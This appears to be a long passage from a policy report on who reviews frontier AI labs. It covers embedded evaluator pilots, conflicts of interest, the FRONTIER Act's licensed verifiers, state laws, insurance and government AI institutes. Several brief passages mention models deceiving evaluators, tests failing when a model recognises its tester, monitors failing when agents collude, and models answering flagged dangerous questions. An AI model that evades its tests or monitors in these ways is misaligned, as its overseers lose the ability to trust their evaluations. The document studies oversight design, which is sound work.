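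Transluce published the fullest terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment. OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. It approves each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI decides whether Transluce can see more than the agreement provides, and Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published terms do not cover early termination, which METR's pilot had allowed.

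METR has some freedom to set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within a training run that OpenAI selected. This limits an adversarial reviewer, who might suspect that the problem is in a different run.

The assessors say the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Apollo said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, and its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

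Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for voluntarily choosing credible groups, but he noted that the company described the programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord commits labs to much less than the pledge, so a lab that falls short of its own promise can now point to an official commitment that it has kept.

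### Donor funding and the rules on independence

The nonprofit METR received its largest known grant, about $17 million, in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from wealthy donors. Apollo started in 2023 on grants from donors including the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It now also markets a monitoring product called Watcher. If a lab became a large Watcher customer, Apollo would have the kind of commercial tie that the AI Evaluator Forum's letter warns against.

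The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on standards and policy for AI auditing and does not audit labs itself. Its executive director, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher and the first author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI launched in January 2026 with about $7.5 million from foundations and individual donors, including employees of frontier labs.

A large advantage of donations over fees is that the reviewer's income doesn't depend on the lab it reviews. If Anthropic shut METR out, METR could still pay its staff and keep publishing, whereas a reviewer that depended on Anthropic's fees would lose its income as well as its access. The disadvantage is that a few donors support much of the field, so losing one could hurt several evaluators.

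Evaluators have written rules to limit these conflicts. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, no lab should own or govern an evaluator, and evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts. They should also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and be able to speak to a lab's board without going through its managers. The Forum's AEF-1 standard sets operating conditions based on terms like these, and evaluators can report how far a lab let them meet each one. METR, Transluce and SecureBio are early adopters. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI, which should make it easier to compare the pilot with other reviews.

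The letter, AEF-1, and the January proposals from Brundage and colleagues do not bind the labs. OpenAI has adopted similar measures in its protocols for assessors, including conflict disclosures and "cool off" periods.

METR has its own test for conflicts of interest, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff write down every potential conflict of the people working on an assessment and how those people contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would trust the assessment materially less. The test is sensible because it considers how the work looks to other people. But METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction, and someone who has spent years in the field may find its friendships and job moves more normal than an outsider would.

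### Whether the evaluators are too close to the labs

Bak-Coleman applies METR's test to the whole field. He maps the evaluators' links to AI companies and charities connected to effective altruism. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. He thinks most people would trust the evaluators less if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were nonprofits funded by those companies' investors, even if every individual behaved well.

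Rajiv Dattani, the METR board member who had been a founding adviser to Transluce, shows how many of these ties one person can have, though none of his are improper. He used to be METR's chief operating officer, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is behind a certification for AI agents, and signed the Forum's letter.

Bak-Coleman does not identify a finding that a donor or a lab changed, and it is hard to predict which way donors would sway a report. A donor with shares in Anthropic would gain from a reassuring report, while one who gives because of worries about extinction may prefer an alarming one. Gyges has attacked the evaluators for being too close to the labs, while the political critics in Curi's report have attacked them for being too close to effective altruism.

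Someone who thinks METR is soft on its friends will doubt its reassuring findings, and someone who thinks it is an activist group will doubt its alarming ones. This is a practical problem for METR even if both critics are wrong about its work, because an unwelcome finding is useful only if people who would rather not believe it have some reason to believe it.

Evaluators respond first by disclosing potential conflicts of interest, as both METR and Transluce do. Readers can then discount a report, but they can't know by how much. Recusal goes further, but rules like Transluce's work for individuals, and Gyges's complaint is about the whole organisation. If METR stopped evaluating Anthropic entirely, someone else would have to do it.

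Few people are qualified to do this kind of review. Even Desai, whose firm competes for the business, says that assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, that technical evaluators know how models behave, and that neither skill alone is enough to assess everything. The labs may be partly responsible for the shortage, though. METR staff have argued in the past that outside review is limited more by the labs' willingness to share information than by METR's own capacity or expertise. If so, labs could enlarge the pool of qualified critics by giving more outsiders access.

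The last reply is that nobody is better placed yet. Large consultancies have better-established rules on independence, but they sell services to the companies that build and use AI. Government institutes depend on ministers. This is a good reason to use the nonprofits now, but not to rely on them alone, and the nonprofits do not argue for that. Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter takes the same position.

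### When a finding is unwelcome

Suppose that in January Transluce concludes that OpenAI's tests miss a common form of deception. OpenAI pays Transluce no fee, so it cannot threaten to withhold one. Transluce controls its own report and can publish the conclusion, subject to limits on confidential material and unreleased models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, so OpenAI's executives cannot hide the conclusion from the board members who oversee them.

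OpenAI and Transluce have not finalised the details of the larger assessment planned for 2027, so OpenAI could still let it lapse. Transluce would lose that work, and other groups hoping to work with OpenAI would notice. The published terms also do not require OpenAI to improve its tests or hold back a model.

One awkward finding has already reached the public, despite Anthropic's redactions. In early November, three weeks after Anthropic announced its access, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reported that the assessment raised fears that leading companies were getting close to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help, and that some people responded by calling for new regulation. This is encouraging, though Anthropic had just made a very public promise to cooperate. A lab with a finished model waiting for release would have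 more to lose from a bad report, and no lab has yet been in that position with embedded evaluators.

This arrangement also depends on labs wanting serious critics. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which the White House now lists in place of xAI, can satisfy the accord with any auditor they like, and hiring a weak one will not make a company look less compliant in January. Even the labs that chose well decided what their critics should examine. The announced work at Anthropic and OpenAI concerns models, training, tests and safeguards. Nobody has the job of attacking the Model Spec or Claude's constitution as a document, so a philosopher or lawyer who thinks one of them is incoherent would need funding from elsewhere.

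## Licensed verifiers, assigned reviewers and insurers

Lawmakers in Congress and several American states want to establish outside review of AI developers in law. Most of their plans rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check whether developers meet set safety outcomes. A reviewer that does the job badly risks losing its licence, but in most of these plans the lab still chooses and pays its reviewer.

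### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The most detailed plan is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and the bill's record on LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026) lists no later action. Unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. The system would run as follows:

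1. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the licensing rules within 180 days of the Act becoming law. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would get problems fixed. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding that the plan was adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer would have to hire a licensed IVO if, over the previous three years, it had taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The developer would choose the IVO.
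3. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only inside the company.
4. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether that was enough.
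5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy.
6. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

An IVO would have a much wider task than the auditors in the White House accord, who only check that a company's controls work as the company intended. The IVO's work would be close to adversarial review, because it could find that a lab's safety framework was too weak even if the lab had followed it perfectly.

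But the bill's standard is loose. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A lab's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. If a lab persuaded its IVO that a model would bring $100 billion in benefits, the model would pass even with a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $50 billion.

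The bill also requires a separate annual audit, which covers smaller developers too and checks only whether the developer followed its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The bill sets no such payment rules for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations. It also does not limit how long an IVO may serve one lab or prevent the lab from replacing it.

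The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on any of six findings:

- Its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- It lost its independence from the industry.
- Its methods became obsolete.
- It broke its other duties under the Act.
- Models it had verified failed to meet the standard.

An IVO could escape the last of these by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the lab did not make. This rewards an IVO for reporting problems early, but it might also lead a cautious one to recommend every fix it can think of, which would make the important ones harder to see.

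Losing a licence could hurt an IVO more than losing some reputation. In the hypothetical case used earlier, honesty was more profitable only if the penalty for being caught was above $60 million. An IVO with four such contracts, each worth $15 million in future fees, would lose $60 million if it lost its licence, which is exactly the break-even point. An IVO with a single contract would lose only $15 million, so it would still gain by shading.

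The other penalties are light. The bill forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent anything material, but sets no fine. If a catastrophe followed, nobody could sue the IVO over damaged property, and victims could win a suit over death or serious injury only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might agree to verify a system whose failure could bankrupt them, but with this much, an IVO that was merely careless would risk losing only its licence.

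The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. These assessments could work like the back-checks in Gujarat if the Under Secretary ordered them often and assigned them to a different IVO, but the bill requires neither.

### State laws and the European code

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, and up to $3 million for later ones.

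The Illinois auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that supplies technology to governments. But the auditor checks only whether the developer complies with its own framework, so a developer could pass by writing a weak framework and following it.

Hiring a reviewer is voluntary under California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, provided the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the company controls the IVO and whether the IVO has any operational or management dependence on the company. If someone sues the company over harm from its AI, a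 completed audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

Developers would have gained more from an earlier version. According to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that the Institute for Law & AI republished, it would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body. That protection would have given labs equally strong reasons to seek verification and to choose a lenient verifier.

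A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered people from carrying out AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how to license IVOs.

Connecticut will try the idea on a small scale. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and a policy institute will evaluate the results, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). BABL AI, an audit firm, says the program starts on 1 July 2027. Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. As in the other American schemes, companies would typically choose and pay their verifiers, according to AI Frontiers.

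The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. For their riskiest models, signatories promise to use outside evaluators who do not depend on them financially, operationally or through management. This is stricter than California's rule, which requires IVOs to manage financial ties but does not list financial dependence among the kinds of dependence it prohibits.

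The Code has two large exceptions. A developer may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. Since the developer runs the search and judges who is qualified, it could avoid outside evaluation by making only a half-hearted search.

The FRONTIER Act would probably override the Illinois audits if Congress passed it, because the bill stops states from placing new obligations on AI developers in this area. In exchange, the largest labs would face a more thorough federal review. But if the IVOs were lenient, no state could require a second review.

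### The case for private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea, which she calls regulatory markets. Developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government and held to its safety standards. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, has argued for a version that he calls private governance and compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit that says it takes no donations from corporations, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

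Supporters of private verifiers argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the labs do, and that a rule written this year may be useless next year. They say verifiers can hire specialists and change their tests as the technology changes, and that competition should push verifiers to improve. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* reports Fathom's proposal for encouraging labs to take part. Courts would presume that verified companies had taken heightened care, though an opponent could try to rebut this.

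Competition is the weakest part of this argument, because verifiers would compete for the labs' business. The main objection in AI Frontiers is that a verifier chosen and paid by the developer has a financial reason to be lenient. The pollution audits and bond ratings described earlier suggest the worry is realistic.

Hadfield's design relies on the government to remove lenient verifiers, so officials must be able to recognise a bad assessment. But the case for private verifiers began with the claim that officials lack expertise. A small expert office could partly solve this problem by rerunning a sample of an IVO's tests, which takes fewer people than reviewing every lab. If the government cannot do even that, it will struggle to use its power to revoke licences.

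### Assigning and rotating reviewers

The most direct remedy is to take the choice of reviewer away from the lab. Congress came close to doing this for credit ratings after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, to create a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The board, with investors in the majority, would have picked the agency that gave each complex security its first rating. It could have used a lottery or given more work to accurate agencies, but it could not have asked which agency the issuer preferred. Issuers could still have bought further ratings from any agency.

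The plan was dropped in negotiations with the House. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea and then to set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary. SEC staff published their study in December 2012 and recommended a round table. The SEC held it the following May but never set up the system.

Critics of the plan argued that investors would treat an assigned rating as officially approved, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. Both arguments also apply to AI. The first problem would be worse, because the public is more likely to read "the government's reviewer found no fault" as "safe". A board could reduce the second by giving better reviewers more work, but it would need a way to tell which ones were better, such as planting known faults and checking who finds them.

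Adding assignment to the FRONTIER Act would require few new institutions, because the bill already provides for a pool of licensed IVOs and for expert panels to advise on licences. A board could name the IVO for each lab and pay it from fees that the labs could not withhold. The board would also need protection, because the labs would have reason to lobby it instead of the reviewer. Fixed terms for its members and a ban on an industry majority would help. If only two or three organisations ever qualified for a licence, though, the board would have few to choose from.

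Rotation is a milder remedy, and regulators have more experience with it. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must hand over after five years, but the firm can stay. In 2011 the body that oversees American auditors asked whether firms should rotate too. It dropped the idea after the House voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid mandatory firm rotation. In the EU, listed companies have generally had to change audit firms after ten years since 2016, or after up to 20 if their country allows it and they put the contract out to tender.

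Rotating reviewers among AI labs limits friendships and the prospect of future fees. It also lets each new reviewer see the previous one's work and perhaps find what it missed. That check depends on having enough reviewers. If three IVOs took turns at the same few labs, each would know that a reviewer it exposed this year might later inherit its own work, and they might all become reluctant to report one another's mistakes.

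Rotation can lose knowledge, since a short term could end just as the evaluator became useful. It can also fail if the reviewed party still picks each new reviewer, as Gujarat's three-year limit showed. Rotation is therefore useful alongside assignment but doesn't adequately replace it.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers instead prefers requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An IVO that wrongly calls a model safe may lose its licence, but an insurer that makes the same mistake has to pay for the damage. The insurer therefore has a reason to assess the risk accurately and charge careless labs more. A lab could still shop around, but an insurer that underpriced the risk to win its business could lose its own money.

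Insurers can also encourage precautions that benefit other people. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner ignores this benefit when deciding whether to pay for fireproofing, but a company that insures the whole street takes it into account.

Insurance is less effective at encouraging safeguards against catastrophes, because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a model causes $1 trillion of damage, and the lab has $10 billion of cover. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million of it. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society but would save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it if it cost $50 million. In the worst case, human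 extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim, so the premium would not reflect that risk.

Losses that arrive together are a second difficulty. Insurance relies on averaging many separate risks. If each of *n* policies has losses with variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, then

*variance of the average loss = σ² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)*

With 100 independent policies, the standard deviation of the average loss is a tenth of a single policy's. If losses have a correlation of 0.25 between policies, the standard deviation is about half of a single policy's, and selling more policies barely reduces it. AI risks are likely to be correlated, because labs use similar methods and one faulty model can fail for millions of users on the same day. There are also very few frontier labs to insure. With five policies, the standard deviation is still 45% of a single policy's even if the risks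 are independent, and 63% if the correlation is 0.25.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money. Under the scheme in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, investors put up the cover in advance, and a separate company holds it in safe assets. The lab pays the investors regular interest. If a defined disaster occurs, the investors lose their money. Because that money is already set aside, the payout doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover for a licence. Investors would still lose no more than they had put in, so more cover would narrow the gap between their loss and society's but not close it.

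Insurers seem reluctant to take this on. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Those are ordinary commercial risks, far smaller than the ones the FRONTIER Act covers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers are pulling back because they cannot see how a customer governs its AI or whether the controls it claims to have exist.

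Cyber insurance had a similar start. According to the Institute for Law & AI, insurers could not tell how often attacks such as ransomware happened because most companies did not have to report them. CSIS says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security, so insurers priced the risk without doing much to reduce it. AI insurers may get better data, since Illinois will require labs to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but reports of small incidents will not reveal much about the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

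An insurer would also need someone to inspect the lab. It might hire METR or an IVO, which would then answer to a client that wanted the truth about insured losses, and that would be better than answering to the lab. But the insurer would have no interest in publishing the findings, and it would care about an incoherent passage in a model's specification only if the passage could lead to a lawsuit. Insurance could pay for some adversarial review of safety claims, but probably for very little review of specifications.

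### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis has proposed an AI industry standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private nonprofit, but federal law in effect makes membership compulsory for firms that deal with the public. It writes rules for its more than 3,000 member firms, inspects them and punishes violations. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

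FINRA's members fund it through fees based on factors such as revenue, staff and trading, and it gets no taxpayer money. Its board has 22 seats: 11 for members of the public, 10 for people from the industry and one for the chief executive. FINRA employs its own examiners, so a brokerage firm does not choose who inspects it and cannot threaten to take its business elsewhere. On this point the FINRA model is better than the FRONTIER Act because it includes central assignment and pooled funding from the start.

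FINRA is independent of any one firm in large part because thousands of brokerages fund it, and losing one firm's fees would hardly affect its budget. If five labs shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would supply a fifth of its income, and ten industry seats would give each lab two. The body would therefore need a larger majority of public members than FINRA has, and the labs' fees would have to be compulsory. No law yet requires an AI developer to join such a body, so a lab that disliked its findings could leave.

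A private regulator also has limited power over its members. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision, because the Constitution restricts how much government power a private body may use unsupervised. An AI body that tried to stop a model's release on its own authority could face the same challenge. The FRONTIER Act would largely avoid this problem, because its IVOs only report and refer, and the Secretary of Commerce issues the order.

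## Public research councils and government AI institutes

Governments can use taxes to pay critics, so that the critics don't work for the labs they review. Research councils award grants to researchers at universities and other institutions, while government AI institutes employ their own staff to test models. Researchers on grants are usually freer to publish, but government testers work faster and often see models before the public does.

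### How a grant pays for criticism

A research council first publishes a call that sets out a subject, a budget and a deadline. If a call asked for critiques of the labs' specifications, a philosopher might propose to look for contradictions in Claude's constitution. The council would send her proposal to specialists for peer review, and a panel would rank it against the others. If it ranked high enough, the council would pay her university to cover her time for a year or two.

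She could then publish whatever she found, because research councils do not normally approve papers before publication. She would keep the grant whether or not she found contradictions. She would not need Anthropic's help, because the constitution is public. Grants could therefore pay for work that none of the evaluators now inside the labs has been asked to do. They would help her much less if she wanted to check a promise about training, since no research council can make Anthropic show her its training runs.

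Peer review could work against an applicant who wants to check a lab's claims. Many of the people best able to judge a proposal about frontier AI have worked for a lab or hope to, and a council that excluded them all might have few reviewers left. Academic reviewers also tend to prefer new ideas to checks on other people's claims. A council could reduce this bias by asking for such checks in its call for proposals.

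### The Haldane principle

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) brings together Britain's seven research councils. Ministers set its budget, but under the Haldane principle they do not pick the projects. UKRI's *Our relationship with the government* explains that experts make those decisions, based on the quality and likely impact of the research. The principle is named after Richard Haldane, who chaired a review of British government in 1918.

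The Haldane principle has fairly weak legal protection. The bill that set up UKRI did not originally mention it, and the physicist Richard Jones pointed out in Soft Machines' *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle* that the bill gave ministers an explicit power to direct UKRI. Parliament then added a definition of the principle, which Naomi Weir of the Campaign for Science and Engineering quotes. But the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* only requires ministers to "have regard to" the principle when they fund or direct UKRI, and it lets them attach whatever conditions they consider appropriate to UKRI's grant.

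A minister would cause a scandal by vetoing a research proposal criticising OpenAI's Model Spec, but could probably deny the critic the same money without a scandal by giving UKRI nothing for a funding call on AI safety.

Ministers can also put public pressure on a council. In 2023 the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, attacked UKRI over the members of one of its advisory groups, and UKRI suspended the group until an investigation cleared them. Times Higher Education's *Science adviser ‘worried’ about breaching of Haldane principle* reports that soon after Donelan's attack, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, said possible breaches of the principle were "a worry", without singling out any minister.

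American researchers have less protection. In spring 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled more than a thousand grants that no longer fitted the administration's priorities, including some for research on misinformation. That August, President Trump ordered agencies to have political appointees review new awards and to treat peer review as advisory. A researcher who planned to criticise a company the administration favoured would have reason to worry about both political review and cancellation.

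### How much money there is

UKRI plans to spend about £1.6 billion on AI over four years from 2026, but this covers every kind of AI research. The NSF ran a $20 million programme on safe AI systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. The programme took its last proposals in January 2024. The Canadian AI Safety Institute started in 2024 with C$50 million for five years. CIFAR, a research charity that gets much of its money from government, runs a research programme for the institute.

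The largest British fund is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with UKRI among its backers. It supports research on keeping AI systems safe and under control, with grants of up to £1 million. It awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest many times that £27 million in evaluation.

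None of these programmes has adversarial review as its main purpose, though some of the research they fund may undermine a lab's safety claims. If a grant-holder proved that a popular way of monitoring AI agents fails when two agents cooperate, any lab that relied on it would have to rethink its safety argument. But a researcher who only wanted to find flaws in Anthropic's latest risk report would have trouble describing that as alignment research.

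### Grants and release dates

The Alignment Project made its first 60 awards in February 2026, about seven months after its launch. That is fairly normal; the NSF, for instance, aims to tell most applicants its decision within six months. In those seven months, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic released three versions of its Opus model about three months apart. A one-year project that started in February 2026 would finish about 19 months after the launch. At that rate, Anthropic would have released six versions of Opus over those 19 months.

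A grant is therefore a bad way to check a claim about one model. Suppose a system card reports that a model's safeguards stop it from helping to make a nerve agent. By the time a grant-funded team publishes a way around them, most users will have moved to a model with different safeguards.

Criticism of a method lasts longer. If a test for deception fails whenever the model recognises the tester, the flaw affects every model tested that way. Criticism of a specification can also last, depending on its target. A paper about the structure of OpenAI's Model Spec would have become outdated when the company reorganised the document in October 2026. An objection to how OpenAI weighs human agency against preventing harm would remain relevant until the company changed that weighting. Long-run claims are an even better subject. If a lab wrongly argues, for example, that it can use today's models to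 supervise more capable ones, that argument will still be worth refuting in two years.

Councils can also move faster than this. NSF staff can approve small grants for urgent research, such as collecting data after an earthquake, without outside peer review, but this gives a few officials more power over who gets the money. Alternatively, a council could choose several groups in advance and fund each for five years to criticise whatever the labs publish. The slow competition would then happen only once, and a group could start work the day a new risk report came out.

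### The British institute

The AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, advises the British government and its allies, and conducts and funds research. Its testing is quick enough to keep up with releases. In its 2024 account of its methods, the institute planned to begin with automated tests, which would take one to two weeks including the report. Worrying results would lead to more manual testing. Serious cases would then go to a full attack by experts or a trial with human users, which could take several weeks.

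The British institute is also the better funded of the two. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

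The AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. Companies cooperate voluntarily, under arrangements such as the institute's research agreement with Google DeepMind. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark did not promise any and replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same answer that October to a question about binding regulatory functions. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), published in November, lists the lack of powers over model access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British policy.

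The institute publishes a good deal of research. In May 2026 it reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. In a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited to MPs on 30 November, it warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

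This is good evidence that working for a government has not silenced the institute, but the letter was an easier test than it looks. It criticised the whole field rather than one company that might withdraw its models, and the warning suited Burnham, who wanted an international agreement on AI.

The institute has been less prompt with Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained by letter that the institute had left a request to meet in July unconfirmed until September, then offered a date when MPs would be away. Without its own statute, the institute answers mainly to ministers.

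### The American centre

The US counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no statute of its own either. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, who also introduced the FRONTIER Act, that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

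The centre has remarkable access for its size. Labs often give it models with reduced or no safeguards, as NIST (2026) explained in May, so testers can see what a model can do if someone gets past its safeguards. Its agreements with the labs also allow testing in classified settings. NIST says the agreements are meant to share information, encourage voluntary improvements and help the government understand AI capabilities and foreign competition, all of which the centre can do without telling the public anything.

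With $10 million, the centre also has to rely on other organisations' capacity. In October, Scale AI published the first test from its partnership with the centre, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and that Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. The finding is useful, but Meta, which builds frontier models itself, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A public tester that relies on such a partner reintroduces a conflict of interest that public funding should have removed. The project also took 20 months from the announcement of the partnership, about as long as the grant in the example above.

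The centre's leadership has been unstable. ABC News reports that the government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026. The next director resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was filling in. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

### The secret testing framework

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models up to 30 days before release. That month, officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. The centre was still not publishing reviews in November, although members of Congress had been asking why since August.

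The administration showed the framework to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and a few other companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to release it to anyone else. In November, officials were still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need tests that are new to the models, because models learn to do well on widely circulated tests. But that does not explain why the public may not know which models qualify for review, what happens after a bad result, or whether anyone outside government will be told about it.

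The secrecy may also make the reviews less useful. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing will not volunteer because they do not know what they would be agreeing to. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the approach violates the rule of law.

At least one of the framework's rules did leak. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that in August the framework exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though officials were considering including them. Research by Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that this exemption matters. The institute found that two leading open models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an exempt model could have the same worrying ability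 that reviewers found in a closed model about half a year before.

### Governments with interests of their own

Both institutes used to have "safety" in their names. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told MPs that "security" better described its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. In the announcement, reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the government promised that the institute would help boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake. This aim is awkward for a reviewer, since an accurate report will sometimes lower confidence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the British institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory.

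The international network of these bodies has also dropped "safety" from its name. It is now a network for "Measurement, Evaluation and Science", according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The new names suggest that governments found safety inconvenient to promise, but they do not prove that the work changed, and better measurement would help any critic.

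In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which changed the American centre's name again. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The new name therefore contains a claim about AI that the centre's staff ought to be testing.

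Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff have also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring it more influence and money. Nobody has shown that officials changed any findings, but if the centre was not publishing findings, officials had no need to change them.

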